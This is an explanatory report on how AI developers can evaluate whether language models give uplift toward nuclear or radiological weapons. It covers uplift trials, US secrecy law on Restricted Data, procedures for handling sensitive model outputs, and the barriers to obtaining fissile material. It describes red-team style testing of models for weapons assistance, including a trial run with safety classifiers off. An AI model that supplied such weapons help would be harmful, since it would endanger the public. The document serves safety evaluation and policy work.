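# Assessing whether AI helps people build nuclear and radiological weapons: secrecy, physical barriers and work with governments

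## What nuclear and radiological uplift is, and why it resists open study

Nuclear and radiological uplift is how much using an AI model raises a person's chance of causing harm with a nuclear or radiological weapon. AI developers have to estimate it because their safety policies depend on it. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon all publish policies that tie a model's release to risk thresholds, and such policies often group chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons together. But the four types differ greatly in what stops an attacker and in how much outsiders are allowed to learn about those barriers. Researchers have openly measured biological uplift by having volunteers do laboratory work. No such trial is public for nuclear weapons, and it is hard to see how anyone could lawfully run one.

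### Uplift as a comparison

A chatbot's answer can be correct and alarming but provide no uplift, if the same person would have found it with a search engine. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) defines uplift as only what the model adds to the results people can get with other public tools, such as internet search. The study is by staff of Amazon and the firm Nemesys Insights.

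Researchers can put a number on uplift in two ways. Where an experiment is possible, they give the model to one group, withhold it from another, and compare the groups' success rates. Where it is not, experts must estimate the chance that the same kind of person would succeed without the model ($p_0$) and with it ($p_1$). Uplift is then either the difference $p_1 - p_0$ or the ratio $p_1 / p_0$, and for rare events these can give very different impressions.

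Uplift also depends on the stage at which someone uses the model. Gupta and colleagues distinguish between help with writing a plan from scratch and help with improving an existing one. In at least one weapon category, the two effects were statistically significant and in opposite directions.

Estimating $p_0$ and $p_1$ requires a threat model, which describes what the person is trying to do. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body of the large AI developers, describes threat modelling as a systematic attempt to anticipate how actors might use AI to cause harm and to map their paths to it. A usable threat model has four parts: the actor, the steps that actor must complete, the barriers that stop people at each step today, and the steps at which an AI model could help.

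A hypothetical example shows why the barriers matter so much. Suppose a plan has two steps, and an actor has a 1 in 1,000 chance of completing the first and, if they do, a 1 in 10 chance of completing the second. The overall chance of success is 1 in 10,000. If an AI model raises the second chance to 1 in 2 without changing the first, the overall chance rises to 5 in 10,000. That is a fivefold relative increase, but an absolute increase of 0.04 percentage points. However much the model helps with the second step, the overall chance can't exceed the 1 in 1,000 chance of completing the first. A developer who tests only the step where the model helps therefore learns little about overall uplift.

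### Nuclear devices and radiological devices

A nuclear device gets its explosive energy from a rapid chain reaction, in which splitting atoms release neutrons that split more atoms. It kills by blast, heat and radiation. Only a few materials, called fissile materials, can sustain such a reaction, chiefly highly enriched uranium and separated plutonium. Nobody can build a nuclear device without fissile material, whatever else they know or own.

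A radiological device spreads radioactive material or exposes people to it, without a nuclear explosion. The harm comes from the radiation and the contamination. Radioactive material gives off radiation as it decays, so the device needs neither a chain reaction nor fissile material. Hospitals and industry use radioactive sources every day, under licence. Sabotage of a nuclear power plant could also release radiation on a large scale, but the attacker would have to get past the plant's security.

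A single finding about "nuclear and radiological risk" is hard to interpret because the barriers to building nuclear and radiological devices differ, so each needs its own threat model. An AI model that helps with one may not help with the other.

### An open uplift study in biology

The clearest public example of an uplift study comes from biology. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gave 153 people with little or no laboratory experience eight weeks in a working laboratory between June and August 2025. Their five tasks together resembled making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was a harmless one that laboratories use to carry genes into cells.

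An independent statistician randomly assigned participants to two groups. One group of 77 had the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers (automatic filters for dangerous conversations) switched off. The other 76 had only the internet. Both groups were taught only safety rules and, in a short course, how to use chatbots. They were given goals and a stockroom list that included irrelevant supplies, and had to work out the rest. The researchers defined success before they knew who was in which group, and couriers mixed the samples so that the assessors could not tell which group each sample came from.

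Four people (5.2%) in the group with AI completed the three core tasks, compared with five (6.6%) in the group with internet only. The difference is well within chance (P = 0.759).

The trial found no uplift, but it could easily have missed some. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%, and so few people finished that the trial had roughly a one in three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The 95% interval for the ratio between the groups runs from 0.24 to 2.62, which is consistent with a substantial effect in either direction. There were also some signs that AI helped. The AI group had higher success rates on four of the five tasks and was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. A pooled analysis done after the fact put the benefit on a typical task at about 1.4 times, though its interval also includes no effect. Both groups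 rated YouTube as more useful than any single AI model, which suggests that much of the difficulty lay in skills people learn by watching. The models tested date from mid-2025 and are now several generations old.

What matters here is that the study could happen at all. It rested on four conditions:

- a task that volunteers can perform lawfully and safely, here with a harmless virus in place of a dangerous one;
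- a known right answer, in this case measurable properties of the samples that participants handed in;
- graders who may say what they found, including why a given attempt failed;
- results that the researchers may publish, which an advisory board of biosecurity, virology and national security experts authorised after weighing the risks.

### Why the conditions fail for nuclear weapons

Researchers cannot give volunteers fissile material and eight weeks to work with it, and they have no harmless substitute like the one used in the biology trial. Growing a safe virus takes many of the same hands-on skills as growing a dangerous one. For a would-be nuclear builder, the main barrier is getting fissile material, which states keep under guard, and a realistic attempt to get it would be a serious crime. Hong and colleagues left the acquisition of materials out of their trial and list this among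 its limitations. A nuclear trial with the same omission would leave out the step that probably decides the outcome. Researchers might find stand-ins for some of the later technical steps, but to choose them they would need to know which skills a weapon requires, and their choice would reveal those skills.

The remaining option is to grade plans on paper, as Gupta and colleagues did. Across the four weapon categories, 527 participants without expert knowledge wrote attack plans, some with a pre-release AI model and some with internet search only. Experts then scored the plans without knowing which had AI help. A difference counted as material if it was statistically significant and at least a tenth of the scoring scale. The radiological plans showed material uplift, while the nuclear plans did not. The model version tested did not yet have its final protections. After the developers added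 training and filters aimed at the problem, the retested model no longer crossed the study's thresholds.

The nuclear half of that result covers only acquiring and moving material, not building a device. Nobody carried out any of the plans, so the scores are expert predictions about what would have happened, as Gupta and colleagues stress. The nuclear result is decent evidence about one model and one part of the path to a weapon, but no evidence about other models or the rest of the path.

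The lack of an open answer key is, I would argue from the sources, the deeper problem.

US law makes information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment it exists, unless the government declassifies it. This information is called Restricted Data, and a tester without access to it cannot tell whether a model has correctly reconstructed a secret or made a confident mistake. In its 2024 safety report on o1, OpenAI wrote that it had used no classified information or Restricted Data, which limited its ability to assess certain steps of weapons development. It concluded that o1 could not meaningfully assist with weapons development, as far as it could test using unclassified information.

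For comparison, the US Government Accountability Office, the investigative arm of Congress, recently tested four commercial chatbots on conventional attacks, covertly asking for help with attacks using explosives or aimed at the electrical grid. According to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test*, outside experts confirmed that the answers were viable, and the office published that verdict while withholding the prompts and the details. FedScoop describes no comparison group, so the test shows what the chatbots would produce but not how much they add to a search engine. Still, experts could check the answers, and their conclusion could be made public.

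The people best able to check a model's answers about nuclear weapons are bound by secrecy. An expert with a security clearance who tells a company that an answer is right confirms a secret, and ruling out a wrong answer narrows the search for the right one. Even an unexplained score can reveal information if the company can vary the question and ask again. Anthropic, which has worked with the US government on nuclear testing of its models, says the sensitivity of the information makes the evaluation difficult for a private company acting alone, and that its government partner had to keep some information classified even while they worked together.

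Publishing a test is risky even if it is written entirely from open sources. A list of questions shows which topics the testers thought important, and a table of scores shows which model answers them best. The Frontier Model Forum's *AI-Nuclear Workstream* warns of "information and attention hazards", meaning roughly that a publication can do harm through what it reveals or where it directs people's interest. The Forum releases material only after domain experts have reviewed it. Biology has the same hazard, but Hong and colleagues could assemble a board competent to judge it, whereas a board without clearances cannot know whether a nuclear paper comes too close to classified information.

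These obstacles reinforce one another and affect work that comes before any test. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* describes secrecy as an obstacle to threat models and thresholds as well as to evaluations. Case Lackner and Kara (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Security Governance*, observe that AI developers have discussed nuclear weapons less than biological or chemical ones, and suggest that the apparent need for nuclear expertise and classified access has discouraged people from working on the subject. They think outsiders can still make significant progress by studying the security of materials and facilities, which does not require the technical details of a weapon. That seems right, though it leaves open whether AI helps people build the device itself.

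Radiological devices are a partial exception. Nobody may rehearse an attack with one, and publication carries similar risks, but the science of radiation and its effects is largely open, so graders have more information to work with. A failure to find uplift therefore deserves a different degree of trust for radiological devices than for nuclear weapons.

### Who can supply what is missing

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) leads the US government's testing of frontier AI models for nuclear and radiological risk, according to the Department of Energy's overview page *AI*. NNSA is the part of the department responsible for nuclear weapons and for countering nuclear threats. According to NIST, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which replaced the US AI Safety Institute in June 2025, is the AI industry's main contact for government testing and leads the unclassified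 evaluations.

CAISI was renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence after an order to drop the words "artificial intelligence", which Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* reported. The older name is still more familiar. NIST's page for the renamed center lists its focus as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, and the Department of Energy as one of the agencies it coordinates with. Nextgov's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026) reported that the center's agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI also allow testing in classified environments. However, NNSA holds the knowledge needed to answer the nuclear question.

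A developer that still has to judge uplift does best to start with the law, which determines what its staff may know, ask and write down. It then identifies which steps actually stop an attacker, assessing radiological devices and nuclear facilities separately from nuclear devices. Testing starts with unclassified information, then moves to cleared government experts for what that information can't cover. The developer bases its safeguards on what those experts can share, then sets a threshold and reports the result.

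## Establish what the law lets a developer know, ask and write down

US law treats nuclear weapons information as secret from the moment it exists, so a company can create a legal problem without seeing a government document.

### Why lawyers call it "born secret"

Congress passed the first Atomic Energy Act in 1946. The Act moved control of atomic energy from the Army, which had run the wartime Manhattan Project, to a five-member civilian commission, but kept the project's strict secrecy. According to the history *Security Classification of Information*, the Act named the protected information Restricted Data and defined it. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which is still in force, kept the category.

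Restricted Data means all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, on the production of special nuclear material (the Act's term for plutonium and enriched uranium), and on the use of that material to produce energy. The U.S. Code's *Classification and declassification of Restricted Data* lets the government declassify such data once it decides they can be published "without undue risk to the common defense and security". The government can also move some data into related categories that are still classified.

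The definition does not mention who produced the data or where they got them. On the "born secret" reading, a physicist who works out a weapon principle alone at home has produced a secret. Zhang and Henderson, in *AI “Born Secret”?*, recall a real case at Princeton, where both of them work. In 1976 an undergraduate there, John Aristotle Phillips, designed a bomb on paper from public information, and they write that the government then classified his work. (The government had itself set young physicists a similar task in the 1960s, in the Nth Country Experiment.)

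Ordinary classification rests on a presidential order. An official must first decide that a particular piece of information needs protection. That protection can expire on a set date, but the protection of Restricted Data never expires automatically.

The definition covers far more than weapon secrets. Most nuclear power stations produce energy from enriched uranium, and people can discuss this openly only because officials have declassified large parts of the subject. The Department of Energy's current regulation, *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018), known as Part 1045, lists areas that officials presume to be unclassified. These include basic science, civilian power reactors (but not enrichment technology), the generic effects of nuclear weapons, and general descriptions of how plants produce nuclear material. Officials presume that detailed weapon designs, the vulnerabilities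 of US weapons and the details of critical production steps are classified. These presumptions are starting points and don't settle the status of any new item.

The Director of the department's Office of Classification does decide whether to classify new information. To classify it, the Director must find that it meets the definition and that its release could reasonably be expected to cause undue risk. The Director considers, among other things, how widely known the information is, whether it would help terrorists, and how much it would contribute to public discussion. If there is significant doubt about the need for secrecy, the Director must not classify it. But until the Director decides, new information that meets the definition counts as Restricted Data.

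Part 1045 adds a step for information that private people produce without a government contract. Only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy can classify it, the decision must be in writing, and the department must then publish a notice. It is not obvious how this step fits with a doctrine under which the same information was already secret, and the answer matters for AI developers.

These rules mostly don't apply to radiological devices. The radioactive sources in hospitals and factories are mostly not special nuclear material, and officials are not allowed to classify information that bears solely on public health and safety. This is one legal reason developers can test radiological questions more openly than nuclear ones.

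Part 1045 may not be permanent. The Department of Energy's *Zero-Based Regulating* (2026), issued in May, would have made it expire after five years unless the department renewed it. Foley & Lardner's *DOE Withdraws Direct Final Rule on Zero-Based Regulating* (2026) reports that the department withdrew the rule in July after objections, but that an identical proposal remained pending. If Part 1045 did expire, the Act would still define Restricted Data, but developers would lose the detailed procedures for getting a decision.

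### Related categories and the export rule

Formerly Restricted Data is still classified, despite its name. It is information that the Departments of Energy and Defense have jointly moved out of the Restricted Data category because it mainly concerns the military use of nuclear weapons. The difference hardly matters to a company without clearances, since it isn't allowed to have either kind.

Unclassified Controlled Nuclear Information is a level below classified information. The Department of Energy's *Identification and Protection of Unclassified Controlled Nuclear Information* applies the category to the design of certain government nuclear facilities, the security of those facilities and their material, and some weapon information that used to be Restricted Data. Information qualifies only if its release is reasonably likely to do serious harm by making theft, sabotage or illegal weapon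 production significantly more likely. It must also be government information, so a company's own research can't qualify, but material the government gives the company can. A developer that receives sensitive but unclassified material, such as the indicators of concern that NNSA has shared with Anthropic, should therefore ask in writing which rules come with it.

The export rule reaches further into a company's daily work. Part 810 of the same code controls *unclassified* nuclear technology and assistance. It covers enrichment, reprocessing, reactors and nuclear fuel, and leaves weapon design to the secrecy rules. The Department of Energy's *Part 810 Frequently Asked Questions* contains three points that an AI developer could easily miss:

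- Sharing controlled technology with a foreign colleague counts as a transfer even if both people work in the same US office. US citizens, permanent residents and people with asylum are exempt. For everyone else the department looks at every citizenship and permanent residency they hold.
- Public information and the results of fundamental research are outside the rule, but an unpublished *analysis* of public information may be inside it. An expert's private commentary on published enrichment papers could therefore need authorisation when the papers themselves do not.
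- A company that is unsure whether it needs specific approval can ask the department for an advisory opinion, which normally takes about 30 days.

Many transfers need no advance approval. The National Nuclear Security Administration's *U.S. Department of Energy streamlines American civil nuclear exports to Thailand* (2026) counts 51 generally authorised destinations, although companies must still report what they send. According to Morgan Lewis' *DOE Adds Thailand to Part 810 Generally Authorized Destination List* (2026), a country qualifies only if it has a peaceful nuclear cooperation agreement with the United States and raises no other US policy or security concerns. Enrichment, reprocessing and heavy water technology need specific approval for every destination. A nuclear threat model is likely to touch on these subjects, so a developer should check its evaluation team's nationalities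 before the team starts writing.

### What secrecy does to a test

Anyone with access to Restricted Data, including contractors' scientists, must follow the "no comment" rule. If they see something in the open literature that is or might be Restricted Data, they may not confirm or expand on its technical accuracy or its classification status. According to the Department of Energy's regulation, comment can do greater damage by confirming where the secret is and that it is correct. The rule still applies after a leak, because unauthorised release does not declassify information. The Department of Energy's older *No comment policy* (2013) applied to classified information in the public domain. The current wording adds information that the person only suspects is Restricted Data.

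Denials can reveal information just as confirmations can. Suppose an expert agrees to tell a company only which of ten model answers are wrong. If the expert rejects seven, the company learns that the other three are probably right. The expert therefore has to respond in the same way to every answer, and the company shouldn't infer anything from a refusal to comment.

Unclassified facts can also become classified when combined. Under Part 1045, officials may classify by association when two or more unclassified facts, combined in a specific way, amount to a classified statement. They may also classify by compilation when the selection, arrangement or completeness of a large number of unclassified items adds enough value to justify it.

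A nuclear test set could easily meet that description. For example, it might contain 500 questions, each drawn from a published paper, sorted by stage of a weapons programme and paired with correct answers. Someone has selected and arranged those questions and tried to make the set complete. A detailed threat model has the same problem. A developer can lower the risk by sampling topics instead of covering them all, and by not writing down how the technical pieces fit together. But nobody at the company can tell exactly when a collection becomes classified. If no classification guide covers it, the Director of the Office of Classification decides whether it is Restricted Data.

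Hiring a cleared expert to write or grade the questions doesn't solve this, because the duties that come with the expert's access still apply in private consulting. If a draft question might contain Restricted Data, the expert must mark it as a working paper and protect it at the highest level it might contain. Before the question leaves the group that wrote it, a classifier trained in that field must review it using approved guides. If no guide applies, the question goes to the Director, who has 30 days to find existing guidance and up to 90 to decide on something new. The department must separately review the question before publication.

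A cleared expert can't type questions into a company's shared document or score answers in its spreadsheet if the material may be classified. The expert can still help with material that is clearly unclassified, and can grade sensitive answers in a classified setting under an agreement with the government.

### United States v. The Progressive

In 1979 the government went to court to stop private citizens from publishing what it called Restricted Data, but the case ended without a final ruling.

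Howard Morland, a freelance writer, wrote an article titled "The H-Bomb Secret: How We Got It, Why We're Telling It" for *The Progressive*, a small political magazine in Wisconsin. He had interviewed scientists and Department of Energy employees, and he maintained that all his information came from unclassified sources, according to *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)*, an entry in MTSU's encyclopedia of First Amendment law. On 2 March 1979 government officials told the magazine's editors that the article contained Restricted Data. According to *The H-Bomb Case*, the editor, Erwin Knoll, replied that he was "incredulous" that a writer with Morland's background could so readily have found such an important secret. The magazine rejected the government's offer to rewrite the article without the disputed material.

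The government then sued. *'Born Classified'* (Goodale, 1979), a column for lawyers written while the case was under way, called the government's theory "unique". It was enough for the information to meet the Act's definition and for the magazine to publish it with the knowledge that the statute requires. The government did not have to show that anyone had leaked the information, or even that an official had classified it. It argued, as Zhang and Henderson quote it, that the danger lay in setting out "concepts never heretofore disclosed in conjunction with one another", so its case did not depend on the individual facts being secret.

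Judge Robert Warren issued a temporary restraining order on 9 March and a preliminary injunction on 26 March. He gave his reasons two days later in *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (Warren, 1979). He recognised that a mistaken ruling against the magazine would seriously infringe First Amendment rights, but thought that a mistaken ruling against the government "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation". As MTSU notes, he saw no plausible reason why the public needed the technical details to debate nuclear policy. He found that the government had satisfied both the Act and the stricter test of grave, direct, immediate and irreparable harm that two Supreme Court justices had set out in the Pentagon Papers case.

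The injunction in *U.S. v. The Progressive* covered only the information in the article that the Secretary of Energy had designated as Restricted Data, and it barred the defendants from disclosing that information until the court could hold a full trial. So even in the leading "born secret" case, an official had identified the secret information before the judge barred its disclosure.

On 12 June Warren held a closed hearing on the defendants' request to lift the injunction, and he left it in place. Newspapers then published the information, so the government had nothing left to protect and dropped the case. *The Progressive* ran the article in November 1979.

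The case never went to a full trial, and no appeals court ruled on whether the injunction was lawful. A preliminary ruling by one trial judge does not bind other courts, so it remains unsettled whether the Constitution allows the government to suppress weapon information that private people have worked out from public sources. It is also unclear whether such information is secret from the start or only once the Secretary has said so.

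### Could a model's output be Restricted Data?

Zhang and Henderson argue that a model that gives instructions for building a nuclear bomb may well be communicating Restricted Data. They see a "high chance" of liability even if the model assembled the answer entirely from public sources, and they cite Morland's article as precedent.

They distinguish models that a company runs on its own servers from models whose weights (the numbers that store what a model has learned) anyone can download. A company can filter what a hosted model tells users, so perhaps only the outputs would be secret. If people can download the weights and extract nuclear information from them, the weights themselves might be Restricted Data, and the developer could not recall them.

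The criminal provisions apply to someone who communicates Restricted Data intending to injure the United States, or with reason to believe that others will use it to do so. Zhang and Henderson point out that Warren seemed to take this "reason to believe" for granted once he had found the information dangerous. They suggest that a developer's own public warnings about nuclear risk could count against it in the same way. That would create a bad incentive by favouring companies that never look for the risk. A developer that tests its model, filters the results and consults the government can at least point to that conduct as evidence that it meant to prevent harm. The Attorney General can also seek an injunction against someone who is about to violate the Act, so a dispute could begin before a release.

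Published legal arguments for the other side are hard to find, but a lawyer could make several. Part 1045 requires a written decision by the Secretary or Deputy Secretary before the department classifies private information, and a model's output is private unless the government commissioned or controls it. Part 1045 also defines information as "facts, data, or knowledge", and a model's error is arguably none of these, even when stated confidently. Output that repeats widely known information should not count as classified either, because officials must consider how widely known something is before they classify it. *The Progressive* also did not settle the First Amendment question for human authors, let alone for software.

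In the AI Now Institute's *Anthropic Has a Plan*, Heidy Khlaaf objects on technical grounds that a classifier meant to stop Anthropic's model Claude from revealing nuclear secrets is moot if Claude never had access to them. This is a fair point about leaks, since a model can't repeat a document it has never seen. It does less to answer the legal worry, because Morland also said he had used no secret sources. The legal issue is whether a model can put public facts together correctly, which is an empirical question.

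No court has settled whether an answer that nobody at the company can verify is "data", whether the developer or the user "communicates" it, or whether model weights can be Restricted Data. Zhang and Henderson are probably right about what the government would argue, but it is much less certain that an appeals court would agree. During testing, though, treating a suspicious output as Restricted Data is a small burden for a company, while wrongly treating Restricted Data as ordinary output could do the company serious harm.

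### Sorting five test items

Suppose a company without security clearances is building a test set on nuclear weapons and comes across one item of each kind below. The sorting follows a cautious reading of the rules, and a company's own lawyers might sort some items differently.

| Kind of item | What the company may do | When to stop and call |
|---|---|---|
| A textbook fact in basic science | Ask it, grade it against the textbook, keep it and publish it. | Call counsel if such items are building up into an organised collection about weapons. |
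| A policy question, such as one about a treaty | Treat it like any other question about politics or history. | Stop if a good answer would need technical detail about a weapon. |
| A summary compiled from open papers | Write it if it covers civilian or safety topics, after checking Part 810 for foreign colleagues. | If it concerns weapons or the production of fissile material, call counsel before writing it. Get the Department of Energy's review before publishing anything that might contain Restricted Data. |
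| A request that an expert confirm an answer | Ask an uncleared expert about open science. | Don't send a cleared expert anything about weapons informally. Go through the Department of Energy or NNSA. |
| An unexpected technical claim by a model | Keep the existing record and limit who can see it. | Stop at once and call counsel, who contacts the Department of Energy. |

The company should write its procedure for unexpected claims from the model before testing begins, because a curious tester's natural reactions will be the wrong ones. Asking the model to elaborate may produce more sensitive detail. Checking the claim against other sources starts to verify it, and posting it in the team's chat creates copies that someone will later have to find. The tester should instead end the session and report that something has happened without repeating what the model wrote.

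Most of these claims will be nonsense, but the tester can't be the one to decide which are. The trigger has to depend on criteria that someone without access to secrets can check: the claim is specific, it concerns a weapon or the production of fissile material, and it doesn't come from a source the tester already has open.

Counsel can then describe the kind of material to the Office of Classification, without including the claim, and ask how to hand it over. Anyone may send the office a written question, but it aims to reply within 60 days, which is slow for an incident, so a developer should arrange a faster contact in advance. Part 1045 requires people to protect possible Restricted Data at the highest level it might contain. A company without a classified setting can't fully do that, but it can isolate the record and ask the office quickly. Counsel should also advise on whether to delete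 the record, because deleting it might destroy evidence and keeping a copy might breach the rules on storage.

### Developers in the United Kingdom and the European Union

In Britain, the Anti-terrorism, Crime and Security Act 2001 makes it an offence to disclose information that might prejudice the security of a nuclear site or nuclear material, if the person intends that result or is reckless about it. Under the Terrorism Act 2000, collecting or recording information likely to be useful to a terrorist can be an offence unless the person has a reasonable excuse. A British developer therefore needs legal advice on its test set even if every item is public. Its security-cleared experts are also subject to official secrets law.

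European Union member states mostly apply their own secrecy laws, so what a developer may know, ask and write down varies by country. The EU's dual-use regulation controls exports of listed nuclear technology from the Union, with exceptions for public information and basic scientific research.

The US rules in Part 810 cover people under US jurisdiction wherever they work, and the subsidiaries they control, so a US company can't avoid them by moving its nuclear evaluation team to London.

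## Find the steps that stop a would-be nuclear builder

A threat model for a nuclear device can start from four stages: obtaining fissile material, building a device, delivering it to a target, and avoiding detection throughout. Listing these stages requires no technical detail about weapons. Terrorist groups and governments face the same stages, but different ones stop each of them.

| Stage | Non-state group | State |
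|---|---|---|
| Obtain fissile material | Has to steal or buy material that a state made | Can make its own, given an industry, money and years |
| Build a device | Works in hiding, with few specialists and no realistic way to test | Has laboratories and staff, and may be able to test |
| Deliver it | Has to move it to the target unnoticed | Usually wants a weapon that a missile or aircraft can carry |
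| Avoid detection | Has to escape police and intelligence services until the attack | Has to escape inspectors and foreign intelligence for years, or accept the consequences |

### Why specialists call material the main barrier

Fissile material is very hard to make. Natural uranium is only about 0.7% uranium-235, the form that can sustain a chain reaction. An enrichment plant raises that share by separating two kinds of uranium atom that behave almost identically, usually with gas centrifuges. Plutonium forms inside a reactor when the common kind of uranium absorbs neutrons, and another plant must then chemically separate it from the used fuel.

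Either route takes a large industry. An appendix to Kristensen and Korda's *World nuclear forces* (2026), a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, lists significant enrichment plants in only 14 countries. In three of those (Argentina, Iran and Japan) the plants were idle or their status was uncertain. Matthew Bunn, a nuclear security specialist at Harvard, told Canada's parliament that 90% or more of the Manhattan Project's work and money went into making the material (testimony on openparliament.ca). He thinks making it is well beyond any plausible terrorist group. The Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, a US think tank, lists four ways terrorists could get a bomb and calls making the material the hardest and least likely.

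That leaves theft or purchase from the large stocks that states already hold. The International Panel on Fissile Materials, an independent group of experts, estimates in *The 2025 update on fissile material stocks* (2026) that the world had about 1,240 tonnes of highly enriched uranium and 570 tonnes of separated plutonium at the beginning of 2025. About 1,100 tonnes of the uranium and 140 tonnes of the plutonium are in weapons or available for them. Russia and the United States hold more than nine-tenths of the uranium. Some of these estimates are rough, and the one for Russia's weapons uranium could be off by 120 tonnes either way.

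The stocks are unlikely to shrink much soon. The United States ended its programme to dilute and dispose of surplus plutonium in May 2025, and Russia formally left a joint disposal agreement that October. India and Pakistan still produce material for military use, and IPFM believes Israel does too.

States protect this material in layers. Under the principles the Frontier Model Forum describes, a thief who gets past one layer should meet another that works independently, and the most sensitive material should get the strongest protection. Sensors and guards detect an intruder, and barriers slow the intruder to give a response force time to arrive.

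Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check whether a government has diverted material to weapons, but they don't guard it. Protecting it from theft is mostly left to the states that own it. The inspectors also see only part of it. By IPFM's figures, about 8 tonnes of the highly enriched uranium and 165 tonnes of the plutonium are under some form of international inspection or monitoring. The plutonium figure includes about 15 tonnes in Russia that the United States has a right to monitor but probably doesn't inspect at present.

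The IAEA also collects reports of material that has escaped control. Physics Today's *IAEA tracks unauthorized incidents involving radioactive material* (2026) counts 4,626 incidents from 1993 through 2025, of which 359 probably involved trafficking or malicious use. Only about 14% of all incidents involved nuclear material of any kind. The IAEA (2019) counted 12 confirmed trafficking or malicious-use incidents with highly enriched uranium between 1993 and 2018, and two with plutonium. Most seizures of potentially weapon-usable material have involved grams, though a few involved kilograms, most recently in 1994.

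The IAEA (2025) recorded 147 incidents in 2024, three of them probably linked to trafficking or malicious use. The total for 2025 was 236, but the agency attributes the rise to retrospective reporting, according to Nuclear News' *More than half of material thefts reported to IAEA occurred during transport* (2026).

This record is fairly reassuring, but it isn't enough to calculate the chance of someone obtaining material. States report voluntarily, the database holds only cases that were discovered, and the agency doesn't know how many sales have succeeded. Most known traffickers were opportunists who planned badly, although a few cases in the past decade looked better organised. A developer that wants a numerical estimate for this stage will have to ask experts, and should expect a wide range of answers.

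### How hard is building once someone has the material?

Specialists have argued about this for forty years, and the answer largely determines how much an AI model could add.

In 1986 a private group of Western scientists and engineers warned that nuclear terrorism was still unlikely but a growing danger. *The Ultimate Terror* (1986), in the Los Angeles Times, reported the warning and noted that US authorities had responded to about 100 nuclear terrorist threats in 11 years, all of them hoaxes. The group's best-known technical paper, *Can Terrorists Build Nuclear Weapons?* (1987), came from Carson Mark, Theodore Taylor and three colleagues, who between them had long experience of US weapons work.

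People on both sides of the debate cite that paper. The University of Vermont's *Nuclear Devices Are Beyond the Abilities of Terrorists*, a file of evidence for student debaters, quotes its judgement that a "fly-by-night terrorist group" could not produce sophisticated devices. The file's title is broader than that judgement, because Mark and his colleagues thought that a group with the right specialists might be able to build a crude device.

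Wier and Bunn (2006) came to a similar conclusion in *Terrorist Nuclear Weapon Construction*. They call a nuclear attack perhaps one of the most difficult missions a terrorist group could attempt. But they see little reason to be confident that a highly capable group would fail if it already had enough nuclear material.

Sceptics reply that this assumes away too much. *Nuclear Terrorism*, a review essay from 2006, calls the threat of a terrorist group building its own bomb "greatly exaggerated" but warns against dismissing it. In *On Nuclear Terrorism* (2007), Michael Levi argues that plotters must succeed at many linked tasks, so defenders can stop them without a perfect defence at any one point. In *Atomic Obsession* (2010), John Mueller counts about 20 hurdles and shows that a group with an even chance at each would clear them all less than once in a million attempts.

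Mueller's arithmetic is right ($0.5^{20}$ is about 1 in 1,050,000), but the result depends heavily on how many hurdles he counts. Merging his 20 hurdles into five, still at even odds, would give 1 in 32. The calculation also treats the hurdles as independent. A group that has cleared the first ten is probably unusually competent, so its odds on the rest should be better than even. It may also be able to retry some steps. Levi's version of the argument is less vulnerable to these objections because it doesn't depend on a particular count.

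### Knowledge that nobody has written down

Research in sociology suggests that building a nuclear weapon is also hard because it requires tacit knowledge. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi's definition of this as knowledge that people have not formulated explicitly and perhaps can't. Their everyday example is riding a bicycle. Explicit knowledge, by contrast, can be put into words or symbols, so people can copy and send it. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), MacKenzie and Spinardi argue that nuclear weapons depend so much on tacit knowledge that the weapons would in an important sense be "uninvented" if all the designers died without successors.

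MacKenzie and Spinardi draw their evidence from history. Their newspaper article of the same year, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, recalls that the physicist Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join Los Alamos because he thought the bomb would be too easy to design, but the laboratory ended up needing several thousand staff. In 1945 the spy Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the American bomb, but copying it still took four years, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to build the original. Britain took longer still to make its copy, even though it had sent scientists to Los Alamos.

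Dennis, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* (2013), an article in the CIA's journal, describes a case where secrecy wasn't the obstacle. When the United States opened a second weapons laboratory at Livermore in 1952, its designers had access to everything Los Alamos had written down, but their first two tests failed badly. Dennis also reports that turning an excellent astrophysicist into a good weapons designer takes about ten years, and that even at the height of the Cold War the country had only about 50 such designers.

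How far does this carry over to a terrorist group? Less far than it first appears, for several reasons:

- The Soviet Union had to build an entire nuclear industry after a devastating war, so the four years don't isolate the difficulty of design.
- Livermore's designers deliberately tried novel approaches. Their failures say little about how hard it is to repeat something that has already worked.
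- All these programmes wanted dependable military weapons, while a terrorist group might settle for something crude that could well fail.

MacKenzie and Spinardi concede that nothing in their research rules out a crude device put together fairly quickly by people willing to take short cuts. But the states in these examples had laboratories, thousands of staff and the freedom to try again, all of which a group in hiding lacks. Dennis concludes that a lack of tacit knowledge probably won't stop a programme, but makes it fail more often early on, cost more and take longer. This delays a state's programme, but a long delay may well end the plot of a group that police are looking for.

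The two sides are closer than they sound, because much of their disagreement is about what counts as success and what kind of group each side has in mind. But the public evidence doesn't settle whether a capable group with nuclear material would succeed eight times in ten or one time in ten. Bunn mentions that governments in several countries have studied the question repeatedly, but the full versions are presumably secret.

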